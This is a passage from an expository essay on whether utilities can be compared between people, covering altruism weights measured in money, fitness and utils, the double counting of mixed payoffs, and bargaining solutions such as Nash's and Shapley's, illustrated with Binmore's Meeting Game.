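A dollar is the same amount of money whether Adam or Eve has it, so measuring gains in dollars allows some comparisons that weights on utils do not. If Adam will give up a dollar whenever Eve gains at least $2, but Eve will give one up only when Adam gains at least $4, then Adam is more generous with money than Eve, whatever scales we choose for their utilities.

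But what a dollar does for each of them may be very different. Suppose Eve lives on $10,000 a year and Seth on $100,000, and that a dollar is worth ten times as much to Eve as to Seth. Adam, who is as rich as Seth, gives each of them a weight of 0.2 when he counts their gains in utils on a common scale. His weight on another person's money is then

weight on money = weight on utils × (utils per dollar for the other person) / (utils per dollar for Adam).

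This comes to 2 for Eve's money and 0.2 for Seth's. Adam would readily hand a dollar to Eve but not to Seth. A researcher who recorded only the dollars would conclude that Adam cares ten times as much about Eve as about Seth, although by assumption he cares about them equally.

Seth's choices among gambles may show that an extra dollar would matter ten times as much to him if he had Eve's income. To conclude that a dollar is worth ten times as much to Eve as to Seth, we also have to assume that they would value money alike if they had the same income, and this assumption is an interpersonal comparison. Measuring altruism in money avoids the comparison only as long as nobody interprets the weight as a measure of concern for the other's welfare.

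Fehr and Schmidt give a reason to ignore, in laboratory experiments, differences in what a dollar is worth to each player. Their subjects "enter the laboratory as equals", know nothing about one another, and take their roles at random. A subject then has no reason to think a dollar is worth more to his partner than to himself, unless he knows he is unusually rich or poor. Anonymity keeps such differences from systematically affecting the results, though a dollar may still be worth more to one player than to the other.

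Experiments with large stakes do not settle whether Adam responds to the dollars Eve gains or to what they are worth to her. Fehr and Schmidt report that the usual pattern of offers and rejections held in Indonesia when players divided the equivalent of three months' income. This fits their formula, in which multiplying both players' money by the same factor changes no choice. But these experiments raise the stakes for both players together. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary Eve's wealth and tell Adam about it.

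Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, asks whether a responder in the ultimatum game would accept a smaller offer on learning that the proposer was poor. He mentions a bargaining experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who varied the lump sums that players received regardless of how they bargained. The players seemed to take these sums into account. Sobel also wonders why subjects should care about each other's money but not the experimenter's. Every dollar a player gains comes out of a research budget, so a subject who counted everyone's money equally would have no reason to prefer a larger total for the players.

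### Offspring

In biology, the unit is fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of surviving offspring. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour animals that help their relatives at a cost to themselves. According to *Hamilton's rule*, it does so when

rb > c,

where c is what the helper loses in fitness, b is what the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they carry the same copy of a gene through common descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for full cousins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an individual's *inclusive fitness*, in simplified form, as its own reproductive output plus that of its kin weighted by relatedness.

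If Adam and Eve are full cousins, his inclusive fitness has the form u_A + a · u_E, with a equal to 1/8. Helping her raises his inclusive fitness if she gains more than eight times what he loses. In Binmore's theory, the way people compare themselves with strangers developed from family weights like this one.

If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are numbers of offspring, the threshold of 1/2 for playing dove is a degree of relatedness. Identical twins, whose relatedness is 1, would play dove, full siblings are exactly at the threshold, and cousins would play hawk.

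Eve's offspring and Adam's can be added together because a gene spreads through copies, and a copy counts the same whichever body it is in. Nobody has to judge whether a child means more to Eve than to Adam. The weight is relatedness, which comes from the family tree, so it does not have to be inferred from anyone's choices.

Measuring gains in fitness also addresses the problem of the rich and the poor. Suppose a piece of meat would raise a starving animal's expected number of offspring by 0.1, but that of its well-fed cousin by only 0.01. Multiplying the starving animal's gain by the cousins' relatedness of one-eighth gives 0.0125, which is more than 0.01, so selection favours the well-fed cousin handing over the meat. The animals' different needs are already included in b and c, which a biologist could in principle measure by counting descendants.

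However, two offspring should count equally only if they are equally likely to pass on a given gene. In a growing population, a child born this year contributes more to later generations than one born in ten years, and a healthy child contributes more than a sickly one. Biologists can correct for such differences, but their measure is then no longer a simple count of offspring.

Another difficulty is that b and c may depend on what the other animal does. Suppose a lone hawk gets 3.5 instead of 3. If Adam switches from hawk to dove, he loses 1.5 and Eve gains 2 when she plays dove, but he loses 1 and she gains 2.5 when she plays hawk. The rule then has no single b or c. Several biologists have concluded that Hamilton's rule works only for additive games, in which the effects of the players' actions add up. *Hamilton's Rule in Non-Additive Games* (Tudge, Brede and colleagues, 2014) rejects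 this criticism, arguing that any symmetric game can be transformed into an additive one. The dispute is about how to calculate the effects on fitness, and both sides accept that offspring can be added across animals.

The most serious limitation of using fitness to compare gains between people is that it measures neither welfare nor preference. If Eve would rather have a quiet life than three more descendants, inclusive fitness still correctly represents how selection acts on Adam's genes, but it is the wrong measure of how much his help benefits her.

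### The other player's utility

A model that is meant to capture what Eve herself wants has to put the weight on her utility. Segal and Sobel's representation, as we saw, does this without comparing Adam's utils with Eve's. It also allows his weight to depend on how he expects the game to go. If σ* stands for the pattern of play he expects, he chooses his strategy to maximise

u_A + a(σ*) · u_E.

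Sobel illustrates such changing weights with a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both go to a boxing match, Adam gets 2 and Eve gets 1. If both go to the opera, he gets 1 and she gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0. Suppose each puts a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff when they expect to meet, and −0.8 when they expect not to, because each blames the other. If Adam expects to be alone at the match, joining Eve at the opera is worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 to him, and staying away from her is worth 0. Eve reasons the same way about joining him. So each goes out alone, and neither wants to change plans.

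Segal and Sobel use a condition they call reciprocal altruism to explain what makes the weight rise or fall. Suppose Adam prefers one strategy to another when he expects a certain treatment from Eve. Now suppose he expects nicer treatment and faces a similar choice, in which switching from the second strategy to the first would change her payoff by exactly as much as before, and his by at least as much. If the switch benefits her, the condition requires that he still prefer it. They prove that, wherever the weights are uniquely determined, this condition makes Adam's weight on Eve's payoff higher in one situation than in another exactly when he considers her behaviour nicer.

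The condition compares Eve's gain in one situation with her gain in another, and does the same for Adam. It never compares his gains with hers, so whether it holds doesn't depend on the units used for each player's gains, although the size of the weight does.

Units could matter because of how niceness is defined. In the earlier paper, Segal and Sobel suggest judging Eve's strategy by the best payoff it allows Adam to get, or by the worst he can end up with. Both methods use only Adam's utility scale. Many people would also consider an action kinder if Eve gains nothing from it. One way to represent this is to take the best payoff Adam could get and subtract the best Eve could get. The ranking of her strategies can then depend on how we scale her utility against his. Segal and Sobel mention this possibility but leave it out of their analysis.

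Sobel points out that many combinations of own payoffs and weights produce the same behaviour in a game, so applying the theory requires taking the own payoffs from choices that Adam and Eve make outside the game. This raises a question of units within a single person, which *Social preferences and expected utility* (Ismail and Peeters, 2023) makes explicit. In the paper, Alice plays a game against Bob, then faces the same choices and sums of money with chance in Bob's place. Her *social utility* is her utility in the game minus her utility when she is alone.

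In Ismail and Peeters's example, Alice's two strategies are worth 4 and 14 to her in the game, and 5 and 15 when she is alone. Her social utility, the first value minus the second, is −1 for both strategies, because she dislikes the inequality of both outcomes equally. Doubling only the values for being alone would change her social utility to −6 and −16, and she would seem to mind one outcome far more than the other. Ismail and Peeters therefore insist that both sets of values belong to one utility function and must be rescaled together. This rule is easier to justify than Tilley's similar rule for two people, because Alice's choices between being in the game and being alone can reveal how her two sets of values are related.

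Some theorists assume that the players' utilities are comparable. Dubey and Tauman (2017), in *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, compare players who value only their own reward, only the other's, or both equally. They show that if each player is equally likely to be in either role, players who value both equally have an equilibrium in which they do at least as well on average as selfish or purely altruistic players.

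Dubey and Tauman assume in a footnote that the same utility function for money applies to both players. Without this assumption, they write, "any notion of altruism or balance would become problematic". They are right about balance, but Segal and Sobel's representation shows that altruism does not need the assumption. Dubey and Tauman consider it natural because people can imagine themselves in one another's position. But if Adam is rich and Eve is poor, imagining her position gives him reason to doubt that a dollar is worth the same to both of them.

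### When more altruism leaves both worse off

Even when payoffs are measured in a suitable unit, putting more weight on another player's payoff doesn't always benefit that player. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, studies how players' own payoffs change when they all put more weight on one another's. If only one person has a choice to make, more altruism can't reduce the total of the players' own payoffs. But when several players have choices, they respond to one another, and everyone can end up with less.

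One of his examples has two firms that produce the same good at no cost. The more they produce in total, the lower the price, so a firm that cares about its rival's profit produces less for any given output of the rival. If the firms care little about each other, there are two equilibria, one with low output and one with high output. As they care more, output falls and profits rise at the low-output equilibrium, while the reverse happens at the high-output one.

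A simple example, with numbers that are not Milchtaich's, helps to explain this. Suppose that near the low equilibrium, a firm's best output is q/2 + 1 when its rival produces q, so both firms produce 2 in equilibrium. If caring lowers each firm's best output by 0.25, both produce 1.5. Near the high equilibrium, suppose the best output is 2q − 4, so both produce 4. If caring lowers the best output by 0.5, to 2q − 4.5, the equilibrium output rises to 4.5. Each firm wants to produce less than before for any given output of its rival, but the only nearby equilibrium is one where both produce more.

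Milchtaich connects the two cases with the stability of the equilibrium. Let g(x, y) be a player's mixed payoff from strategy x when the other plays y. In a symmetric game for two players, y is stable if every other strategy x close to it satisfies

[g(x, x) − g(y, x)] + [g(x, y) − g(y, y)] < 0.

The first bracket is what a player gains by switching from y to x if the other has already switched, and the second is the gain if the other has not. Stability means that switching doesn't pay on average when the two cases are equally likely. Milchtaich proves that if the equilibrium changes continuously with the weight and remains stable, more altruism raises the players' own payoffs. If the sum is above zero for every nearby x, more altruism lowers them. (The proof also requires that the equilibrium not stay the same over a range of weights.)

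Players cannot always avoid losing from altruism by moving to a better equilibrium. Milchtaich describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors with only one equilibrium, which is unstable. Each player's own payoff there is about −0.411 if both are selfish and about −0.437 if each puts a weight of 0.4 on the other's payoff. He also shows that everyone can lose from altruism even at equilibria that are stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

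Because the game is symmetric, a single weight can describe both players without favouring either. We can conclude that both players lose without comparing their payoffs to each other, since each player's payoff is lower than it was before.

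## Can the mixed payoffs themselves be compared or added across players?

Suppose we have settled how Adam's own payoffs compare with Eve's, so that one util of u_A and one util of u_E stand for equal gains. Own payoffs then have the common unit that Harsanyi requires before anyone adds two people's utilities. Mixed payoffs still lack one, because each player's mixed payoff is a new utility scale and someone must choose its unit.

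Suppose Adam gives Eve's payoff half the weight he gives his own, and Eve is selfish. We can write his mixed payoff as u_A + ½u_E. Multiplying by ⅔ gives ⅔u_A + ⅓u_E, which represents the same preferences. Suppose we now compare two outcomes, X and Y, by adding the two players' mixed payoffs.

| Outcome | Own payoffs (Adam, Eve) | Total if V_A = u_A + ½u_E | Total if V_A = ⅔u_A + ⅓u_E |
|---|---|---|---|
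| X | 10, 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6.67 + 0 = 6.67 |
| Y | 0, 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

X has the larger total in one column and Y in the other, although the two columns describe the same two people.

Maximin has the same problem. Suppose P gives Adam and Eve own payoffs of 4 and 6, Q gives them 6 and 5, and Eve's mixed payoff is just her own payoff. If Adam's mixed payoff is u_A + ½u_E, the lower of the two mixed payoffs is 6 under P and 5 under Q, so P is better. If Adam's mixed payoff is multiplied by ⅔, it becomes ⅔u_A + ⅓u_E, and the lower of the two is 4.67 under P and 5 under Q, so Q is better.

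Both ways of writing the formula are in use. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) makes the weights add up to 1, which keeps the final utilities about as large as the payoffs they combine. He notes that most earlier work instead gave a player's own payoff a weight of 1, and he describes his choice as convenient rather than necessary. The choice makes no difference when predicting what Adam will do.

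The choice of formula affects how Adam compares with Eve. Suppose each has an own payoff of 10. With a weight of 1 on his own payoff, Adam's mixed payoff is 15 and Eve's is 10, so his love for her seems to have made him better off than she is. With weights that add up to 1, both have 10. One could argue that caring about somebody adds to a person's life, or that it only redirects attention the person would have given to something else. Adam's choices can't settle this, because both formulas predict the same choices. The common unit for own payoffs can't settle it either.

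### Counting the loved twice

Even if everybody agrees to give own payoffs a weight of 1, the total has a peculiar property. Adding V_A = u_A + a · u_E and V_E = u_E + b · u_A gives

V_A + V_E = (1 + b)u_A + (1 + a)u_E.

When the mixed payoffs are added, Eve's own payoff counts once through her and again, with weight a, through Adam. If a is ½ and Eve is selfish, a gain of 10 for her outweighs a gain of 14 for him only because he loves her. If he hates her and a is −½, her gains count for half as much as they would if he were indifferent to her. If a is below −1, every gain of hers lowers the total.

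The distortion cancels when a and b are equal, because both players' own payoffs are then multiplied by the same number. In a larger group, it cancels only if everyone receives the same total concern. If ten friends each give Eve a weight of 0.1 and nobody cares about Seth, each of her utils counts as much as two of his in the sum of mixed payoffs.

Making each player's weights add up to 1 does not help. If V_A = ⅔u_A + ⅓u_E and Eve is selfish, the total is ⅔u_A + 1⅓u_E, so Eve counts twice as much as Adam because he cares about her.

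Double counting can even lead us to recommend something that nobody wants. Suppose Adam and Eve are thinking of buying a car together for $1,500. Each would pay $600 to use it and another $300 for the other to enjoy it. These amounts total $1,800, more than the price, yet both would prefer to keep the money if it were suitably divided. Without the car, they have $1,500, and $600 each makes up for not having it, which leaves $300 to share. However they had planned to split the price, some division of the money leaves each better off even before counting their concern for each other. Since each also wishes the other well, both prefer it to buying the car. The $1,800 includes the value each places on the other's enjoyment of the car but omits each one's concern about the other's share of the price.

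### Leaving out preferences about other people

One remedy is to add up only the players' own payoffs. Harsanyi came to this view in two stages. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he first excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from social utility. He argued that a utilitarian helps people out of goodwill towards everyone, and that such goodwill can't require helping one person hurt another.

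Harsanyi later excluded benevolent preferences as well, using the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *personal* preferences, about what one has or does oneself, and *external* preferences, about what other people get. Dworkin imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, in which some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If their votes count, each swimmer benefits from the admirers' preferences as well as their own. Harsanyi similarly worried that counting external preferences would give people with many well-wishers more than an equal share of consideration.

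The objection is that this discards part of what people want, sometimes the part they care about most. For example, a father who gives his daughter's payoff twice the weight of his own would willingly lose 3 utils for her to gain 2, since his mixed payoff changes by −3 + 2 × 2 = 1. If she cares only about her own payoff, she wants this too. But the sum of their own payoffs falls by 1, so a planner who leaves out his love for her must count the change as a loss, even though both of them prefer it.

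Such a conflict requires a weight above 1. Someone who gives another person's payoff a positive weight of at most 1 accepts a loss only when the other person's gain is larger, so the total of own payoffs also rises. The objection therefore has little force for mild benevolence between friends, but a good deal for parents, who may weight a child's payoff above their own.

A defender of exclusion can reply that the father is still free to make the sacrifice, and that the total is only meant to guide what others do for the family. But this reply doesn't help a doctor who has time to treat only one of them when both have asked for the daughter to be treated.

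It is also hard to say which preferences are about other people. Adam's wish to have dinner with Eve is about both of them. If he grieves when she falls ill, the grief is his own suffering, and a total that omits it understates the harm her illness does. To exclude external preferences, we would have to separate what Eve's illness does to Adam from what he merely wants for her sake, but the single weight a does not distinguish the two.

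### Caring about the other's total utility

If Eve loves Adam in return, some of her happiness depends on his, and he may care about that part too. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, turns this into a puzzle about a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other. They wear flimsy clothing, so each can see the hedonimeter (happiness gauge) on the other's abdomen.

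In the linear version of mutual concern, the mixed payoffs are

V_A = u_A + αV_E and V_E = u_E + βV_A.

Putting the expression for V_E into the one for V_A gives V_A = u_A + αu_E + αβV_A, and therefore

V_A = (u_A + αu_E) / (1 − αβ).

Eve's mixed payoff is (u_E + βu_A) / (1 − αβ). If α and β are both ½, the denominator is ¾, so V_A is 1⅓u_A + ⅔u_E. If each player's own payoff is 2, each mixed payoff is 4. Jamison obtains such solutions as the limit of a process in which the players start from their own payoffs and repeatedly adjust to each other's happiness. In this example, each player's payoff would rise from 2 to 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4.

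As long as αβ is below 1, the denominator only rescales Adam's payoff. His preferences are those of a man who maximises u_A + αu_E, so when only two people are involved, his choices can't reveal whether he cares about Eve's own payoff or her total utility. (With more people they can. If Eve also cares about Seth, an Adam who cares about her total utility will make sacrifices for Seth, whom he may never have met.)

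But the answer changes how much weight the couple get relative to somebody else. Suppose a planner adds up the payoffs of Adam, Eve and a selfish Seth, whom neither of them cares about. The table shows how many of Seth's utils one util of Adam's or Eve's is worth in that total.

| Weight each gives the other | If they care about own payoffs | If they care about total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
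| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |

Adam and Eve would make the same choices between themselves under either column. But a planner who used the last column would sacrifice almost anything of Seth's to please a devoted couple.

The unit also affects a result that Jamison finds surprising, which is that it takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish opponent than with an altruistic one. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 0 if they cooperate and −6 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim −9. If Adam's weights add up to 1, he needs a weight of only 0.25 on Eve's total utility to cooperate when she is selfish, but 0.4 when she gives equal weight to her own payoff and his total utility. Jamison explains that an altruistic victim is consoled by the defector's gain.

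That can't be the reason, because Adam is indifferent at the threshold. Defecting doesn't change his total utility, so it gives Eve no consolation. The thresholds differ because Jamison's convention gives the altruistic Eve a weight of only ½ on her own payoff, which halves the effect of her loss on the number Adam cares about. If own payoffs always have a weight of 1, he needs a weight of ⅓ in both cases.

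### When αβ reaches 1

If α and β are both 1, each player's utility is the player's own payoff plus the other's utility. If both own payoffs are 1, V_A must be 1 more than V_E and V_E must be 1 more than V_A, which is impossible. In Jamison's process, the utilities go from 1 to 2 to 3 and keep growing without limit.

When the weights exceed 1, the equations have a solution again, but higher own payoffs now make both players worse off. With weights of 2 and own payoffs of 1, the formula gives each player (1 + 2)/(1 − 4) = −1, while the adjustment process goes from 1 to 3 to 7 and keeps rising. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call such a solution absurd, and Jamison defines utility by the limit of the process partly to rule it out.

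This limit on mutual concern does not depend on the players' units, since rescaling their utilities does not change the product of the two weights. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when people's interdependent utilities determine each person's utility function over who gets what uniquely, and which changes to the system leave the resulting preferences unchanged. He shows that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers the well-behaved systems. For two people with positive weights, the condition is that some choice of scales makes both weights less than 1, which is possible exactly when αβ is below 1. Weights of 2 and 0.25 qualify, since tripling Eve's utilities turns them into ⅔ and ¾.

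### What can be said without adding

Ray and Vohra prove a result about mixed payoffs that doesn't need a common unit. They study games in which other people's actions affect a player only through those people's payoffs. If such a game also meets some technical conditions, every Nash equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. The result holds whether the players love or hate one another.

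The linear case shows why. Suppose u_A depends only on what Adam does and u_E only on what Eve does. Adam can't affect u_E, so he makes u_A as large as possible, and Eve does the same with u_E. If they love each other, both mixed payoffs are then at their highest. If each instead puts a weight of −½ on the other's utility, a change that lowers both own payoffs pleases Adam only if Eve loses more than twice as much as he does, and pleases Eve only if he loses more than twice as much as she does, so no such change can please both.

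The main technical condition, which Ray and Vohra call coherence, is that each combination of actions determines exactly one set of utilities and that these do not grow without bound. They illustrate its importance with Hatfield and McCoy, two enemies who enjoy whiskey and put a weight of −2 on each other's utility. In the only solution to their equations, drinking lowers the drinker's own utility, so in equilibrium both abstain and get 0, although each would get ⅓ if both drank their fill.

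The condition as Ray and Vohra state it depends on how the players' utilities are scaled. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) point out in *Affective interdependence and welfare* that for two players with linear concern, it requires both weights to lie between −1 and 1, whereas their own proof needs only αβ < 1. Their version is preferable here because rescaling one player's utilities can move a weight across 1 without changing anyone's preferences.

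None of this gets players out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Eve plays hawk, she directly lowers Adam's own payoff, whatever she gets out of it. Ray and Vohra show that the dilemma can be written as one of their games only by giving up coherence or by letting a player's utility jump as the other's changes. Heifetz and colleagues find that efficiency can also fail when people divide a fixed supply of a good. In their example, own payoffs are logarithmic and Eve is selfish. If Adam has nine-tenths of the supply and puts a weight of ½ on Eve's utility, both would be happier if she had more.

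Where the theorem applies and everybody's concern for others is positive, one set of payoffs is best for all the players. Any weighted total with positive weights is highest there, so the choice doesn't depend on how the players are weighed against each other. If some players hate others, several outcomes can be Pareto optimal, and using a total to choose among them requires a rate of exchange between the players' utilities. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, if the own payoffs are concave, an equilibrium with linear concern maximises some weighted total of final utilities. But they derive suitable weights from how much the players care about each other, so maximising that total does not show that the equilibrium treats the players fairly.

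### Players whose mixed payoffs coincide

Mixed payoffs look easiest to compare when both players have the same number in every cell, as Tilley's Hester and Lester do with weights of .5 and .5. If Adam's mixed payoff V_A and Eve's mixed payoff V_E both equal ½u_A + ½u_E, we can safely add them, because V_A + V_E and V_A + 10V_E put the outcomes in the same order.

Adam's and Eve's matching numbers do not show that they are equally well off, or that they gain equally from a change. If we multiply Eve's mixed payoffs by 10, the numbers no longer match, but she and Adam still have the same preferences. Once we add Seth's payoffs to theirs, multiplying Eve's by 10 can change which outcome has the highest total.

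Two people also cannot reach this agreement by caring about each other's total utility in the way described above. Adam and Eve rank everything alike only if αβ is 1, but the equations break down at that value.

Players can also have equal mixed payoffs when their own payoffs are unequal. If Adam's own payoff is 20 and Eve's is 0, both have a mixed payoff of 10, the same as if each had an own payoff of 10. A planner who applied maximin to the mixed payoffs would be indifferent between the two outcomes and would see no inequality to correct in either.

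## Which solutions to bargaining problems need comparisons, and do real bargainers make them?

Players can bargain over an outcome themselves instead of leaving the choice to a planner who adds up their payoffs. A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of payoffs the players can reach by agreement and the payoff each gets if they don't agree. A solution is a rule that picks one of the available pairs in every such problem. Only some solutions need a rate of exchange between Adam's utils and Eve's.

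Binmore's Meeting Game shows the difference. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they can't agree on one, Adam's payoff is 4 and Eve's is 2. Each player's gain from a place is their payoff there minus their payoff if they don't agree.

| Location | Adam | Eve | Total | Gains (Adam, Eve) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | −4, 34 | none: Adam would rather not meet |
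| 2 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 2, 34 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 50 | 12, 32 | 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 51 | 15, 30 | 450 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 52 | 18, 28 | 504 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 24, 24 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 56 | 30, 20 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 36, 16 | 576 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 52 | 40, 6 | 240 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 42, −2 | none: Eve would rather not meet |

The utilitarian solution picks location 8, which has the largest total. The equal-gains solution, which many theorists call egalitarian, picks location 6, where each player gains 24. Nash's bargaining solution picks location 7, which has the largest product of gains. According to Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, two rational players with equal bargaining power would settle on roughly location 7 if they bargained face to face and neither appealed to fairness.

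Now multiply all of Eve's payoffs, including her failure payoff, by the same number.

| Eve's payoffs multiplied by | Utilitarian | Equal gains | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 3 to 8 (all tie) | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Doubling Eve's payoffs doubles every product of gains, so the largest product is still at location 7. The utilitarian choice, however, moves to a location Eve likes much better, because her satisfaction now adds more to the total. The equal-gains choice moves to one she likes less, because a smaller improvement now gives her the same numerical gain as Adam.

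(In the last row, location 8 is only the nearest thing to equal gains, with 36 for Adam and 32 for Eve. *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010), a blog post that works through the game, suggests meeting at location 7 on weekdays and location 8 at weekends. Exactly equal gains in fact require the reverse, five days in seven at location 8, which gives each player an average gain of about 34.3.)

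The solutions also treat the failure payoffs differently. Suppose Eve has an alternative that makes not meeting worth 12 to her, on her original scale. The utilitarian choice is still location 8, since the totals don't include failure payoffs. The equal-gains choice moves from 6 to 5, and Nash's moves from 7 to 6, both in her favour.

### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from the product. He laid down conditions that a solution should meet, and proved that only the product of gains meets them all. Later writers usually list these:

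- Efficiency: the players do not settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the players would agree on some outcome, they still agree on it after losing some of the options they would have rejected.
- Scale independence: rescaling either player's utilities does not change which outcome they agree on.

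Nash built the last condition in from the start by treating each person's utility function as fixed only up to rescaling, so he did not list it among his numbered assumptions.

The Meeting Game can illustrate his short proof. If we count Adam's gains in units of 30 and Eve's in units of 20, location 7 gives each of them 1. Locations 3 to 8 then have total gains of 2, and the others have less. Now suppose a larger, symmetric problem contains all these options and others, but none with a total above 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the players would agree on gains of 1 each. If we then remove the extra options, they still agree on location 7, by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

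The same argument works for any bargaining problem in which the players can use lotteries. If some option had a total above 2, a lottery between it and (1, 1) would give a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.

Scale independence allows the first step, in which Adam's unit and Eve's unit change by different factors. The equal-gains solution violates only this one of the four conditions, provided the players can throw away some of their gains. A theorist who keeps the other three and wants equal gains on a particular pair of scales has to give up scale independence and explain where the scales come from.

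Adam and Eve should obviously reach the same agreement if we only rewrite Eve's utilities with larger numbers, but that is not a good enough reason to accept this axiom. As Roth and Malouf (1982) point out in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, a solution defined on utilities alone must also give matching answers for two different situations whose utilities happen to be related by a rescaling. For example, one pair of bargainers may be dividing a dollar, while another pair divides chips that are worth twice as much to one of them. The axiom therefore makes a substantial claim, that nothing matters to the agreement except each player's own preferences among gambles.

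*Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* confuses the two readings. It objects that many people would find Nash's solution unfair, because a player whose scale we double gets double the satisfaction at the same location. But doubling the scale gives nobody more satisfaction. A good related objection is that Nash's solution would treat two Eves alike if they had the same preferences among gambles, even if one really cared twice as intensely about everything as the other.

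It can do this because it depends on risks. Suppose Adam offers location 8 and Eve holds out for 7. If she accepts, she gets 18. If she holds out, she gets 22 if Adam gives way and 2 if they fail to meet, so she is willing to run a risk of up to 20 per cent of not meeting. Adam gets 40 at location 8, 34 at 7 and 4 if they fail to meet, so he will run a risk of only about 17 per cent to get 8. If the player who is less willing to risk a breakdown gives way, they meet at 7. When Eve offers 6 and Adam holds out for 7, she is the one less willing to take the risk, so she gives way. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed this comparison of risks in 1930. Each percentage comes from one person's utilities alone, so rescaling can't change it.

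In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 utils and Jack gains 5. Nash warns that the utility functions are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill got the better of the deal.

### When the players can pay each other

All three solutions agree if the players can pay each other in a suitable currency. Suppose the payoffs in the Meeting Game are dollars, so that meeting at location 8 is worth $40 to Adam and $18 to Eve. Their total is $58 if they meet there and $6 if they don't meet, which leaves $52 to share. If they meet there and Adam pays Eve $10, each gains $26. This agreement gives the largest total, equal gains, and a product of gains of 676, compared with 600 at location 7 without payments.

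Game theorists call utility *transferable* when this is possible. Player i's utility then has the form

uᵢ = vᵢ(outcome) + mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the money the player receives, or pays if it is negative. The formula assumes that the players have enough of something they can hand over, that every unit of it adds the same amount to a player's utility, and that this amount does not depend on what else they agree to. On von Neumann–Morgenstern scales it also implies that nobody minds risk over the sums in question. Nash offers it as an approximation for cases where the utility of money is close to linear over the range that matters.

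We choose each player's unit of utility so that a dollar is worth 1, which doesn't assume that a dollar gives both players the same satisfaction. Suppose that on the original scales a dollar adds 1 util for Adam but only half a util for Eve. Then each of her utils is worth $2 to her, and location 3 has the largest total in dollars, with $16 for Adam and $68 for Eve. They meet there, Eve pays Adam $26, and each gains $38 compared with not meeting.

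Adam and Eve are both content with this. But they have maximised the total they are willing to pay, which, like a weight on money, is a poor guide to welfare if Eve is much richer than Adam.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two views of utility in bargaining theory. Nash's solution fits the view that utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers with no meaning of their own. The utilitarian and equal-gains solutions fit the view that utilities represent something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

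### Shapley's weights

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), the game theorist Lloyd Shapley argues that bargaining makes differences in utility comparable between people, because it forces them to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. Negotiators may compare utilities to be efficient, making the total as large as possible, or to share the gain equitably. Shapley accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if we can scale the players' utilities so that the outcome is both efficient and equitable.

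On the original scales of the Meeting Game, equity points to location 6 and efficiency to location 8. If we double Eve's utils, equity points towards 8 and efficiency to 3. Both point to the same location only if we multiply her utils by 1.5. Location 7 then gives each player a gain of 30, and its total of 34 + 33 = 67 ties with locations 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for the largest.

For two players, the outcome that Shapley's test selects is always Nash's. If g_A and g_E are the gains at Nash's outcome, the weight on Eve's utils is

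w = g_A / g_E,

which is 30/20 here. As with the weight in Adam's mixed payoff, doubling Eve's utils halves this one, to 0.75, and leaves the outcome the same. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extends the approach to players who don't know everything about each other, whose agreement is equitable and efficient on scales of "virtual utility".

The 1.5 depends on the available meeting places and the players' alternatives, although it looks as though two people with incomparable utilities have produced a comparison just by bargaining. Between locations 3 and 8, every move trades 3 of Adam's utils for 2 of Eve's, or the reverse. If Adam receives another invitation for the evening, so that failing to meet Eve is worth 30 to him instead of 4, the largest product of gains is at location 8. He gains 10 there and she gains 16, so the weight on her utils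 falls to 10/16, or 0.625.

Before the invitation arrived, one of Eve's utils was worth one and a half of Adam's. It is now worth less than two-thirds of one, though neither of them likes any of the ten places more or less than before. The weights describe the terms on which the two can deal with each other, so they measure bargaining strength. It would be very odd to conclude from the change that Eve's enjoyment now matters less, or that there is less of it. A planner who used these weights to add up welfare would side with whoever had the better alternative to a deal.

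### Fixed proportions

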